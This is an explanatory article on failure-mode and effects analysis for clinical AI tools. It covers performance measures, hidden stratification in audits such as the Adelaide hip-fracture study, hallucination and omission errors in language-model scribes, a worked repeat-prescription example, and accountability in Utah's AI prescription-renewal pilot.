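# Failure-mode analysis for clinical AI tools: how a system fails and who is accountable when it is wrong

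## What failure-mode analysis of a clinical AI tool is

Failure-mode analysis of a clinical AI tool is a structured study of how the tool goes wrong in use. The people doing it list the failures they can foresee, judge how much harm each would do and whether anyone would notice in time, and decide who is accountable for it. They do this because a tool that is right most of the time can still fail badly on one kind of patient. The method comes from engineering, where it is called failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). Hospitals had used it on their own procedures, such as dispensing drugs, for about twenty years when a group of medical researchers set out a version for AI in 2022.

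A clinical AI tool is software that uses machine learning to inform or make decisions about a patient's care. The software learns its rules from examples, such as thousands of X-rays labelled with diagnoses, whereas older medical software followed rules that experts wrote. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether medical devices may go on sale, had authorised more than 1,300 AI products by December 2025. Of these, 1,039 were imaging tools, according to Applied Radiation Oncology's *Radiology AI Tools Dominate Latest FDA Device Approvals* (2026).

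### The kinds of tool

An image reader marks signs of disease on a scan or photograph. One such tool looks for hip fractures on X-rays so that an emergency department can get the patient to an orthopaedic team sooner.

A risk score estimates the chance of a future event. *Understanding Artificial Intelligence (AI) for the Electrophysiologist* (Ramanathan and Trayanova, 2026) gives the example of models that use demographic details, other illnesses, medicines and laboratory results to predict stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat.

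Clinics use language models to summarise records or to draft reports and advice. These models write by predicting the next likely word, so they can produce fluent but false sentences, known as hallucinations. There is little research on how these tools fail. *Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models*, a review of studies on summarising clinical text, found that only six studies, a fifth of the total, analysed failures, and only one looked at risks to patient safety.

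Some systems act alone, such as IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, the eye damage that diabetes causes. The FDA permitted its sale in April 2018. Lee (2018), writing for the American Academy of Ophthalmology, described how the software interprets the images itself and returns one of two results. Managed Healthcare Executive reported that it was the first authorised device to give a screening decision without a clinician also having to interpret the image. IDx-DR belongs in a separate category from other image readers because no clinician has to check its reading.

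### Errors, failure modes and the usual measures

*The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) defines an algorithmic error as any inaccurate output, including one that could do harm if not caught in time. It also counts outputs that are correct for a bad reason. For example, a skin-cancer tool that has learned to respond to the surgeon's ink mark instead of the mole beside it may give the correct answer for one patient, but it can't be trusted to do so for the next.

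A failure mode is a pattern of such errors, or in their words "the tendency to malfunction in the presence of certain conditions". Their example is a tool that reads X-rays for hip fractures and was wrong on 2.5% of cases overall. The auditor noticed that patients with abnormal bones or joints appeared repeatedly among the errors, had every such hip in the data labelled, and found an error rate of 50% in that group. A hospital that knows about this failure mode can act on it, for example by sending those X-rays straight to a radiologist.

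People's actions can also go wrong, and an analysis of the software alone would miss those failures. *Using Health Care Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* (DeRosier, Stalhandske and colleagues, 2002) defines failure modes as the different ways any step in care can fail to achieve its purpose. For example, when confirming a patient's drug allergies, staff may fail to record them or may record only some.

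Tool makers usually report performance with a few standard measures. In an invented example, a fracture-detection tool assesses 1,000 people, 100 of whom have a fracture.

| | Tool raises a flag | Tool raises no flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No fracture | 45 | 855 | 900 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the tool flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of people without it whom the tool clears, here 855 of 900, or 95%.

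Both figures depend on the operating point. The software gives each X-ray a score and flags those above a cut-off that somebody has chosen. With a lower cut-off and no retraining, the same software might catch 96 of the fractures but flag 135 healthy people, raising sensitivity to 96% and lowering specificity to 85%.

The AUC (area under the curve) measures how well the scores rank people across all possible cut-offs, so it does not depend on choosing one. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen person with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

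A clinical AI tool can have a high AUC and still miss a worrying number of cases. Liu and colleagues reproduce results on ten datasets for one tool that reads retinal images. In a Singapore study, its AUC was 0.919 and it caught every eye that needed referral. On a Mexican dataset, its AUC was higher, at 0.950, but it missed about 8 in 100 of the eyes that needed referral. Someone choosing by AUC alone would pick the result with more missed disease. The true gap may be modest, because the Singapore sample was small and the margin of error for the share of eyes caught extends down to 92.5%.

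### How FMEA reached medicine and then AI

A 1949 US military manual set out the original procedure, in which engineers classified equipment failures by their effect on the mission and on safety. NASA adopted it for the Apollo programme, and Ford introduced it to car making in the 1970s after problems with its Pinto, according to PSQH's *Healthcare FMEA in the Veterans Health Administration* (2009). ECRI's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2019) gives the same sequence but cites one of the same authors, so it adds little independent support. A review, *Healthcare Application of Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)* (2025), puts the first use in the early 1940s.

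The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for former members of the armed forces, found that the industrial version fitted patient care badly. Industrial teams score each failure from one to ten on three scales and combine the scores into a risk priority number, which they use to rank the failures. When VA staff tried this on care processes, DeRosier and colleagues report, severity repeatedly scored 10 because a patient is likely to be hurt whenever a care process fails, so the severity scale did not help distinguish one failure from another. The VA's patient safety centre rewrote the definitions, borrowed the idea of a decision tree from food safety, and introduced the result to its hospitals by videoconference in August 2001. The published account followed in May 2002, and by 2009 all 153 VA medical centres had adopted the method.

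Other health systems took up FMEA. The 2025 review found 163 healthcare studies published between 2003 and 2023, which together listed 9,564 failure modes. Radiotherapy was the largest field. Only four studies dealt solely with hospital computing, so medicine had little practice using FMEA on software, let alone software that learns.

Liu and colleagues built FMEA into a wider audit for medical AI, adapting a framework that Raji and colleagues had designed for AI in general. More recently, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) described an "AI-FMEA" that lists each failure mode with its typical causes, the signals that would reveal it and the controls that would limit it. The causes it lists extend well beyond the model and include unclear rules for escalating a problem and automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output over contrary evidence.

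FMEA is limited because a team can only list failures it can imagine, and a model trained on data may rely on features that no clinician would think of. The model's mistakes also differ from human ones. Most human errors in reading images are failures of perception, such as searching the picture incompletely or stopping after finding one abnormality, and software does neither. Liu and colleagues therefore treat FMEA as a guide to thinking, not as proof that a tool is acceptable or that the team has found every risk, and they put more weight on testing.

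### The two questions

The whole task comes down to two questions. How does this system fail, and who answers when it is wrong?

A pilot in Utah shows why a single performance figure can't establish how a system fails or who is accountable. Since January 2026, residents have been able to renew about 190 medicines for $4 through an AI service called Doctronic. The company reports 97% agreement with human doctors and no adverse events. But some medicines on the list, such as levothyroxine for the thyroid, need blood tests for safe use. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) relays a point from researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that nothing public shows the system can see a patient's results. If it cannot, one plausible failure mode is renewing a prescription that the latest test would have changed, and the 97% figure doesn't show how often that happens. The same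 researchers trace responsibility through the developer, a contracted physician who checked an earlier batch of requests, the state agency, the pharmacy and the patient who accepted the terms of service.

How a clinical AI tool fails and who is accountable when it is wrong both depend on how the tool and the clinician divide the work. In a manual process, a person does the step without the tool. In a shared process, someone has deliberately decided what the tool does, what the person does and when one hands over to the other. In a fully automated process, the tool's output takes effect without a clinician reviewing that case.

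Utah plans to move prescription renewals from work shared between physicians and an AI system towards automation. In the first phase, a physician approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026). In the second, a physician reviews each renewal soon after it has gone out, by which time the patient may have taken the first tablet. After that, the system works by itself and calls a clinician only when its own rules require it. Perrone (2026) reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that doctors were still reviewing every order in July and that the company expected full automation soon.

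Accountability is the duty to explain a decision or failure, correct it and bear its consequences. Liability, the legal duty to compensate for harm, is one form of accountability, and covering it does not ensure the rest. Doctronic, for example, carries malpractice insurance, so money may be available to an injured patient. But the state's agreement frees the company from the usual duty to keep each patient's medical record and provide it on request, and without a record it is hard for anyone to explain what happened.

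### Who does the analysis, and what each can change

The developer can change the tool itself by retraining the model on more of the cases that went wrong, moving the operating point, or rewriting the instructions to exclude some patients. Large changes may require another regulatory review. The developer cannot easily know how a particular hospital works, including who reads the output overnight and what that person does next.

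A hospital usually cannot alter the model and rarely sees its code. It can standardise the images that go in, require a human check for certain patients, restrict the tool's use or withdraw it. It can also test the tool on its own cases if the developer provides a way to submit them. Liu and colleagues hold the institution accountable for choosing to bring a tool into its care, and see an audit as a way to show that it took the choice seriously.

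Regulators control whether a tool may be sold and for what use, and they can demand changes, but they do not run the clinic and often depend on what the company tells them. Under the *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can require modifications, but the office's update about three months into the pilot rested largely on two monthly reports from Doctronic. According to Nonalgorithmic, ten volunteer clinicians were reviewing the company's figures by November. Ramanathan and Trayanova point out that formal clearance covers only a fixed version of a model for a stated use, and that clinicians remain responsible for deploying it properly.

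No one has settled who should lead the analysis. Liu and colleagues favour a joint effort by developers, users and health-care managers, since each holds information the others lack, but concede that few clinicians are trained to do this work. The Royal Australian and New Zealand College of Radiologists has recommended that each imaging department appoint a radiologist with the skills to audit its AI tools regularly.

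### The steps in order

The VA's method and the medical algorithmic audit overlap a good deal. Together with the decisions about people, they give this sequence:

1. State what the tool is for, on which patients and in whose hands, and name any outcome so severe that it must never happen.
2. Assemble a team that includes people who do the work every day and some who have never seen it, because newcomers question habits that insiders no longer notice.
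3. Map the clinical process, including what happens before the tool receives its data and after it gives its output.
4. List the ways each step can fail, with causes and effects.
5. Score the failure modes and rank them, so that the worst get attention first.
6. Test the tool by examining its known errors, its results in subgroups of patients and its behaviour on deliberately difficult cases.
7. Work out how automation bias could weaken the human checks that the plan relies on.
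8. Decide which steps stay manual, which are shared and which the tool may carry out alone.
9. Agree before first use who must explain, correct and pay for each kind of failure.
10. Watch the tool in use and review individual failures and near misses. Mui (2026), in *AI Morbidity and Mortality*, proposes tracing each event from its trigger, through the mechanism and the effect on care, to a corrective action. Any new failure mode goes back into the list at step 4.

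## What an average accuracy figure leaves out

Accuracy is the share of all cases that a tool gets right. A missed disease and a false alarm count as equal mistakes, and the figure doesn't show which patients are affected. In an invented example, 100 of 10,000 patients have a disease, and two tools are each 98% accurate. Tool A misses 10 of the patients with the disease and raises 190 false alarms, while tool B misses 60 and raises 140.

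| | Missed disease | False alarms | Accuracy | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 10 | 190 | 98% | 90% |
| Tool B | 60 | 140 | 98% | 40% |
| Always answers "healthy" | 100 | 0 | 99% | 0% |

Two diagnostic tools can have the same accuracy even if one misses six times as many sick patients as the other, because accuracy counts missed cases and false alarms equally. If the disease is rare enough, a program that labels every patient healthy will be more accurate than both.

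*What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) discusses software that sorts bone marrow cells to help diagnose multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The diagnosis depends on plasma cells, which may make up only 1 to 15% of the cells in a first sample. The software can therefore have a high average accuracy because it classifies all the other cells correctly, and still do badly on plasma cells.

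Sensitivity distinguishes A from B, but it is also an average. If A's 10 misses are spread evenly, each patient with the disease has a one-in-ten chance of being missed. If all 10 are in one group of 20 patients with the disease, such as those who have had earlier surgery, the tool misses half of that group and none of the other 80. Its accuracy is still 98% and its sensitivity still 90%, so a doctor who sees only those figures has no reason to send the group for another test.

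### The hip-fracture study

An average accuracy figure doesn't show whether errors cluster in one group of patients, as a hip X-ray tool's errors did in patients with abnormal bones. Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022) tested the tool before anyone used it on patients, and reported the results in *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system*. They had trained the model on 45,786 hip X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia. For the main test, they randomly picked 400 other X-rays from the hospital's emergency department, 200 with a fracture and 200 without. They determined which X-rays showed a fracture from X-ray reports, later scans, surgical records and at least six months of follow-up. Five radiologists read the same images without clinical notes.

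The model's AUC was 0.994, against 0.969 for the radiologists. At its operating point it missed nine fractures and raised one false alarm, giving a sensitivity of 95.5% and a specificity of 99.5%. No doctor in the study matched it on either measure. The scoring somewhat disadvantaged the radiologists, because an answer of "likely fracture, needs further imaging" did not count as finding the fracture. When the researchers counted doubtful fracture answers as positive, the radiologists' AUC rose to 0.985.

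The team then tested the unchanged model on 81 X-rays from Stanford University's hospital in California. The AUC was still 0.980, but sensitivity fell to 75.0%, as the model missed 10 of 40 fractures. Fractures still mostly scored higher than healthy hips, but many scored below the cut-off of 0.62 that had worked in Adelaide. To catch more than 95% of fractures, the researchers had to lower the cut-off to 0.0001, which reduced specificity from 100% to 87.8%. With only 40 fractures, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity is wide, at roughly 59% to 87%, but the whole range is below the Adelaide result. The researchers judged that the original cut-off would make the tool unusable at Stanford.

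The 50% error rate for abnormal bones in the Adelaide images comes from three errors in only six cases of severe hip deformity or Paget's disease, which distorts bone. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 88%, and even the low end is nearly five times the overall error rate of 2.5%. The 50% estimate is probably too high, because the auditor defined the group after noticing its members among the errors. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues treat the finding as a lead to follow up. It justifies extra care with such X-rays while more cases are collected, but it doesn't establish 50% as the tool's error rate for these patients.

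The model also missed a displaced fracture, in which the bone has clearly moved out of place and a doctor would easily see the break. Breaking down the results by fracture type did not reveal this problem, since the model's AUC was 1.000 for both moderately and severely displaced fractures. The broken pieces may have formed a curve that resembled the outline of a healthy hip, but one case is not enough to confirm that. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, the radiologist who led the study, said in the University of Adelaide's *Algorithmic audit for safer medical AI systems* that only the audit had revealed these risks.

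A later study of a commercial product adds to the concern about unusual bones. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* (Pauling, Laidlow-Singh and colleagues, 2025) tested the software on 48 children with osteogenesis imperfecta, a genetic condition that makes bones brittle. The software was right on 74.8% of examinations, compared with about 90% in an earlier study of adults. It missed 80 of 206 fractures, while the radiologists missed 41 on average.

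When the radiologists reread the images with the software's help, their accuracy per examination rose from 83.4% to 90.7%, largely because false alarms fell from 59 to 36. But the average number of individual fractures they missed rose from 41 to 47. Whether fewer false alarms justify more missed fractures depends on what happens to a child whose fracture goes unseen, which the accuracy figure doesn't measure. The assisted reading always came second, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

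### Hidden stratification

Hidden stratification occurs when a tool is less accurate on a group of cases than it is overall, and nobody has labelled that group separately. Larger groups have the most influence on average accuracy, so a tool can fail badly on a small group with little effect on the average.

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes a dangerous failure in a model for detecting collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. The model's overall AUC was 0.87. A radiologist reviewing the errors noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. The team then labelled the test images by whether a drain was present and found an AUC of 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without.

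Patients with a chest drain have already had treatment and are at much less risk. An untreated collapsed lung can kill, and the model did worst on untreated patients. They had little effect on the overall accuracy figure because 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain.

The same paper found milder gaps in an earlier test of the Adelaide hip model. The model caught 98.1% of fractures overall but 90.0% of subtle ones, which made up 6% of the total. Rarity, faint visual signs, unreliable labels and misleading clues such as the drain seemed to contribute to such gaps. A model that sorted limb X-rays into normal and abnormal also did poorly on worn joints, but the researchers thought this gap unlikely to matter clinically because worn joints are rarely an important or unexpected finding.

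Checking results by age, sex and other recorded categories can reveal failures that an average hides, but only in groups that someone has recorded. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that important failures do not always match the patient information developers have. Differences in how a machine took the image can also degrade results without appearing in any clinical record, according to *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026).

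A breakdown of accuracy by group can also mislead when a group contains few cases. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) used 60 patient descriptions, each varied in 16 ways, to test how urgently OpenAI's consumer health tool told people to seek care. The tool did worst on the most and least urgent cases. It rated 52% of emergencies as less urgent than they were, and AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* reports that it overstated the urgency of 65% of non-urgent cases.

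*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) showed that the 52% comes from only four patient descriptions. Each was tested in 16 versions, and the tool got 33 of the 64 wrong. On the basic version of all 60 cases, it was right 80% of the time and underrated one of the four emergencies. The team also gave the four emergencies to six other models, which underrated them 17% of the time when they had to choose a letter, as in the original test, and 50% of the time when they answered in their own words. All of those free-text errors still advised care the same day. The concentration of errors in emergencies deserves attention, but four invented patients cannot establish how often the tool would be wrong about real ones.

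### Why machine errors differ from human ones

Human readers mostly fail by overlooking something, and a hospital can plan for that with a second reader or better screens. An image model's typical mistakes come from learning whatever features separated the labels in its training images. If most collapsed lungs in those images have a drain beside them, the model can do well in training by detecting the drain, without any information that a drain is a treatment.

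Oakden-Rayner and colleagues note that medical experts work hard to learn to recognise rare, dangerous and subtle forms of disease. Training a model only to get as many labels right as possible puts no comparable emphasis on these cases. A doctor and a model with the same error rate can therefore fail different patients, with different consequences.

Software and clinicians sometimes make similar errors. In *Improving pediatric hip fracture detection using deep learning*, a model mistook children's growth plates, where bone is still forming, for fractures. A junior radiologist and an emergency physician also mistook normal features of growing bone for fractures. A hospital therefore can't assume that a clinician will catch whatever the software gets wrong, or that the software will catch a clinician's errors.

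### Compared with what?

Clinicians fail too, and a tool with strange failures may still save more lives than the care it replaces. Emergency departments in England take about 2.1 million X-rays a year. *Systematic assessment of the medical utility of radiology and diagnostic Artificial Intelligence*, a trial protocol, cites estimates that staff miss a fracture on 3.7 to 8.7% of these X-rays. That would be roughly 78,000 to 183,000 X-rays a year.

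Some direct comparisons favour the software. In *Artificial intelligence‐based diagnosis of non‐displaced femoral neck fractures*, Salzmann, Diallo and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial tool on X-rays of 197 hip fractures in which the bone had not moved out of place. The tool missed two, while the hospital's routine radiology reports had missed 15. These fractures are hard to see, so the advantage is real. But the study excluded displaced fractures, so it could not have revealed an obvious miss like the Adelaide model's.

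Other tasks give the opposite result. In *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection*, AI services used to detect bleeding in the skull missed 45 cases and raised 293 false alarms. Radiologists who could see the software's output missed 12 cases and raised four false alarms.

The objection is right that a tool need not be perfect, but average accuracy is still not enough to judge one. Suppose doctors working alone would miss 30 of the 100 sick patients in the opening example, spread evenly across the groups, while tool A's 10 misses all fall in the group of 20.

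| Who reads the case | Missed among the other 80 | Missed in the group of 20 | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors for everyone | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Tool A for everyone | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Tool A for most patients, doctors for the group | 0 | 6 | 6 |

Replacing the doctors with the tool would prevent 20 misses overall but make care worse for the group of 20. A hospital that knew about the failure mode could do better than either the doctors or the tool alone, if staff could recognise those patients in advance.

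A fair comparison must also weigh errors by the harm they do. Tool A has 90 fewer misses than the program that always answers "healthy", but it raises 190 false alarms. It is the better choice if one miss does more harm than about two false alarms. That is likely for a serious disease, but less likely for a trivial one with a risky follow-up test. *Diagnostic Accuracy of a Multi-Target Artificial Intelligence Service* sorted a tool's errors on CT scans by severity. Of 377 errors, 266 were minor, such as overlooking tiny harmless cysts, and 20 were major, including eight missed liver lesions.

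*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) applied harm weights to medical advice from language models. It used 100 cases built from questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists, and physicians rated the benefit and harm of 4,249 possible actions. Depending on the model, the advice could have led to severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6% of cases, compared with 37% for doing nothing. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a needed test.

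Doing nothing is a weak baseline, since most of these patients would otherwise get a doctor's advice. The study also tested 101 generalist physicians, who scored better with AI help than without it but still below many of the models working alone, which supports the objection. However, the study measured potential harm on written cases, and its automatic grader often counted advice as missing when a model had only implied it.

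Better answers from an AI tool may not make patients healthier. *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* cites a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics where an AI system improved the recording of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not change how often treatment failed.

The Swedish breast-screening trial MASAI came closer to the comparison patients need. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports on about 106,000 women randomly assigned to standard reading by two radiologists or to AI-supported reading. In the AI group, software marked suspicious areas on the scans and decided whether one or two radiologists read each one. The main measure was interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*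 explains that these tend to be more aggressive, so the measure captures serious failures.

There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, including 75 invasive cancers in the AI group and 89 in the other. The ratio of the two overall rates was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial gives good evidence that AI-supported screening left at most slightly more of these cancers undetected, but it did not establish that it left fewer.

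## Mapping the clinical process and listing the ways it can fail

A hospital needs to know what a tool is for and which steps of care it will change before it can compare the tool with existing care. The team defines the purpose first, then maps the steps from patient data to action and lists how each could fail.

### Purpose, effect and events that must never happen

Developers write the intended-use statement, which describes the task, the patients, the setting and who acts on the output. Liu and colleagues expect the hospital to check it against how its own clinic works. The team can then look for errors first where the statement is vague or doesn't match the clinic. If the statement describes adults and the clinic also sees teenagers, the team needs to find out how well the tool works for teenagers.

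The intended effect is the change in care the hospital wants. In the Adelaide hip-fracture audit, the aims included faster admission and surgery and fewer unnecessary scans. Hospitals can want different things from the same software, so they will count different outcomes as failures. Where the aim is faster surgery, a correct flag that nobody reads until morning is a failure.

The team also names the events so severe that they must never happen, such as surgery on the wrong limb in ordinary hospital care. Liu and colleagues suggest starting with how similar systems without AI go wrong.

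### A worked example: repeat prescriptions

Suppose a British general practice wants a language model to draft decisions on repeat prescriptions, the long-term medicines that patients reorder without seeing a doctor each time. The practice and its software are hypothetical. Its scope might read as follows:

- For adults on a stable dose for at least six months, the model reads the request and the record and drafts "issue", "refuse" or "needs review", with a short reason. A doctor decides.
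- Patients should get an answer in two working days instead of four, and no more of them than now should receive medicines when their blood tests are overdue.
- The practice must never issue methotrexate, an arthritis drug that patients take once a week, with instructions to take it daily, which can kill. It must never issue a medicine to someone with a recorded severe allergy to it, or send one patient's prescription to another.

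The group mapping the process should include a doctor who signs prescriptions, the receptionist who handles requests, a local pharmacist, whoever runs the practice's computers, someone from the developer and a patient. Each knows part of the process that the others don't. The receptionist may know that some patients phone because they can't use the app, and that a colleague types in their requests from memory. The developer knows which parts of the record the software leaves out.

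Together they might draw eight steps and find at least one failure in each.

| Step | Failure | Cause | Effect | How someone would notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The patient asks for a medicine | The patient reorders a blood thinner that the hospital has replaced | Nobody took the old one off the repeat list | The patient takes two blood thinners and may bleed | The pharmacist sees both, if one pharmacy supplies them |
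| 2. Software collects the record | The latest kidney test is missing | The hospital sent it as a scanned letter, which the software can't read | The dose is too high for the patient's kidneys | The doctor sees an old test date, if the screen shows dates |
| 3. The model drafts a decision | The draft removes one of two ramipril tablets as a duplicate | The model misses that the two strengths add up to the intended dose | Blood pressure rises | The doctor adds up the daily dose, or a later reading is high |
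| 4. The screen shows the draft | A warning at the end of the reason doesn't appear | The screen cuts off text after two lines | The doctor approves without seeing the warning | Staff try long drafts before launch; after that, probably nobody would |
| 5. The doctor decides | The doctor approves a wrong draft | Dozens of earlier drafts were right and the clinic is running late | The patient gets an unsuitable medicine | The pharmacist queries it, if the prescription itself looks odd |
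| 6. Staff act on the decision | Nobody books the review that the doctor asked for | No one is in charge of the review list | The patient runs out of epilepsy tablets and has a seizure | The patient phones, or a daily check finds old items |
| 7. The pharmacist checks and supplies | The pharmacist supplies a medicine although a blood test is overdue | The pharmacist can't see the practice's results | Liver damage goes unseen | The practice runs a monthly search for overdue tests |
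| 8. The patient reports problems | A side effect never reaches the record | The message goes to a separate inbox | The model drafts another approval next month | The patient complains again or goes into hospital |

The path already has safeguards, chiefly the doctor's signature and the pharmacist's check, and the map should record what each can detect. In this practice, the pharmacist can spot a dangerous combination of drugs but cannot detect the missing kidney test at step 2. The doctor may miss it too if the screen shows only what the software collected. Both checks would then rely on the same incomplete record, so they would give much less protection than two independent checks.

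### What a real test adds to the list

The ramipril failure at step 3 is a real case from *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025), in which a language model reviewed the medicines of 277 patients in north-west England. One patient, a 56-year-old woman, was taking ramipril tablets of 2.5 mg and 1.25 mg. The model recommended stopping the 1.25 mg tablet, but she needed both because her doctor intended a dose of 3.75 mg, which no single tablet contains.

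An experienced clinician judged every answer. The model flagged all 206 patients who had a problem with their medicines, and wrongly flagged 12 of the 71 who didn't. But it got the whole answer right, including what to do about the problem, for only 130 of the 277 patients, or 46.9%. The clinician could see the model's answers while judging them, which probably inflated the results.

The researchers sorted 178 failures into five patterns:

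| Pattern | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too confident when information was uncertain | 51 | Recommended withholding methotrexate without asking the specialist, which could have caused a relapse |
| Followed a guideline that did not suit the patient | 49 | Recommended restarting four heart medicines in a frail woman of 80 who had come off them nine months earlier |
| Misread how British care works | 30 | Took two tablet strengths for a mistake |
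| Got a fact wrong | 25 | Stated that a heart medicine, Monomil XL, contained an opioid |
| Right goal, unsafe route | 23 | Recommended stopping a contraceptive before arranging another |

In the clinician's view, about 92% of the failures would have caused no harm or mild harm if someone had followed the advice without checking it. One failure, advice to stop verapamil at once in a patient who took it to control heart rate, could have caused severe harm. The hypothetical practice would be asking its model a narrower question, so it can't assume the same failure rates, but it can still check whether its own model could fail in each of these ways.

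### Where failures enter

It helps to sort the list by where each failure arises, because that usually determines who can prevent it. Liu and colleagues warn that without this sorting, staff may blame the algorithm for everything.

Input data can be wrong before the tool receives it. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two AI scribes, tools that listen to a visit and draft the clinical note, on simulated consultations with 20 planted interpreter errors. One scribe carried 11 of the errors into the note and the other carried 12. They did worst on the ten errors in translating the patient's words, of which one scribe repeated eight and the other repeated all ten. A doctor who doesn't speak the patient's language has little chance of catching these errors.

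A wrong training target is harder to see, because the model may do what its developers trained it to do. Developers who want to predict something that nobody records, such as a patient's need for care, have to train on a stand-in. One algorithm in US hospitals used the cost of care to choose patients for extra help. Black patients had less access to care, so they had cost less than equally ill white patients, and the algorithm rated their needs as lower. *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation* (Alu, Oluwadare and colleagues, 2026) cites the finding by Obermeyer and colleagues that correcting this would have raised the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Checking how well the algorithm predicted cost would not have exposed the problem. A repeat-prescription model trained on a practice's past approvals would have a similar flaw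 if the practice had often renewed medicines when patients' blood tests were overdue.

The model can give different answers to the same medical question. Wu and colleagues made 1,000 variants of their 100 advice cases by changing details that should not have affected the recommendations, and every model did worse on the variants. Normand and colleagues ran their system ten times on the same records and got highly consistent results for only 14% of patients. The model could therefore draft a request correctly in the practice's trial and get the same request wrong the next month, even if nothing had changed.

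In a display failure, the output is correct but the way it is displayed misleads the reader. The cut-off warning at step 4 is one example. Others would be a draft that stays on screen after the doctor opens the next patient's record, or a risk of 0.2 that one reader takes as 20% and another as 0.2%.

Users can misunderstand an output, ignore it or accept it too readily. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports that doctors at the University of California, Davis, left 143 of 960 AI-drafted notes unedited. Some of those notes may have needed no changes, so the figure doesn't show how many doctors failed to check them. Automation bias makes users more likely to skip checks as a tool gets better.

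Workflow failures happen when work passes between people. At step 6, the model's draft and the doctor's decision are both right, but the patient still has a seizure because nobody was assigned to book the review.

Finally, some failures come from the organisation. If the model goes down after a year of use, the practice may no longer have enough staff who can clear the requests by hand. A supplier may update the model without telling anyone, so that last year's test results no longer apply. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026) notes that the accuracy and biases of AI scribes can change over time and recommends regular evaluation. Staff may also use a tool beyond its purpose, for instance by letting the repeat-prescription model handle a first request for a new drug. A regulator may not have checked for any of these problems. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses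 wrong in NHS records* that England's health service was using 27 scribe products in August 2026, none of them regulated as a medical device.

### How language models fail

Language models need their own entries because their errors read as smoothly as their correct sentences.

The best-known failure is invented content. In the Davis pilot, one draft note included an instruction for a patient to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan. Some inventions distort something that was said. SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026) describes a test by Fox and colleagues, who ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes. In one consultation, a clinician suggested a thumb splint and then chose a wrist brace, but the note recorded that the clinician had applied the splint.

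Hallucinations can cluster in predictable places. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* found that when small open models summarised reports of clot removal in stroke patients, 45% of the hallucinations concerned which side the blocked vessel was on. A team that knows this can require a person to check the side every time.

Omission is harder to notice, since nothing on the page looks wrong. One Davis draft left out a patient's weight loss, fatigue and change of medicine, which together could point to serious illness. *IatroBench* (2026) scored six models separately for harm from omissions and harm from wrong advice, and omissions scored worse in all six. Opus, one of the six models, also did the scoring, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

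Wrong doses deserve a separate line in the list of failures because a small error in a number can do great harm and still look plausible. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, a scribe that used video as well as sound recorded a 145 mg medicine as 160 mg.

A model may also repeat or build on wrong information it is given. *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease* cites research in which models gave detailed answers to made-up clinical information in up to 82% of cases. Letting the model look up documents before it answers is a common remedy, but *Large language models in healthcare* reports that this introduces new failures when the documents are incomplete, out of date or irrelevant. In the repeat-prescription example, a discharge letter with last year's dose could lead to a confidently worded draft with the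 wrong dose.

False reassurance is an error that makes a patient seem safer than they are. In tests of AI scribes for the Canadian province of Ontario, notes stated "no masses found" when nobody in the recording had mentioned masses, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*. The video scribe recorded a prawn allergy as no known allergies. Errors like these can stop the next clinician from asking about masses or allergies.

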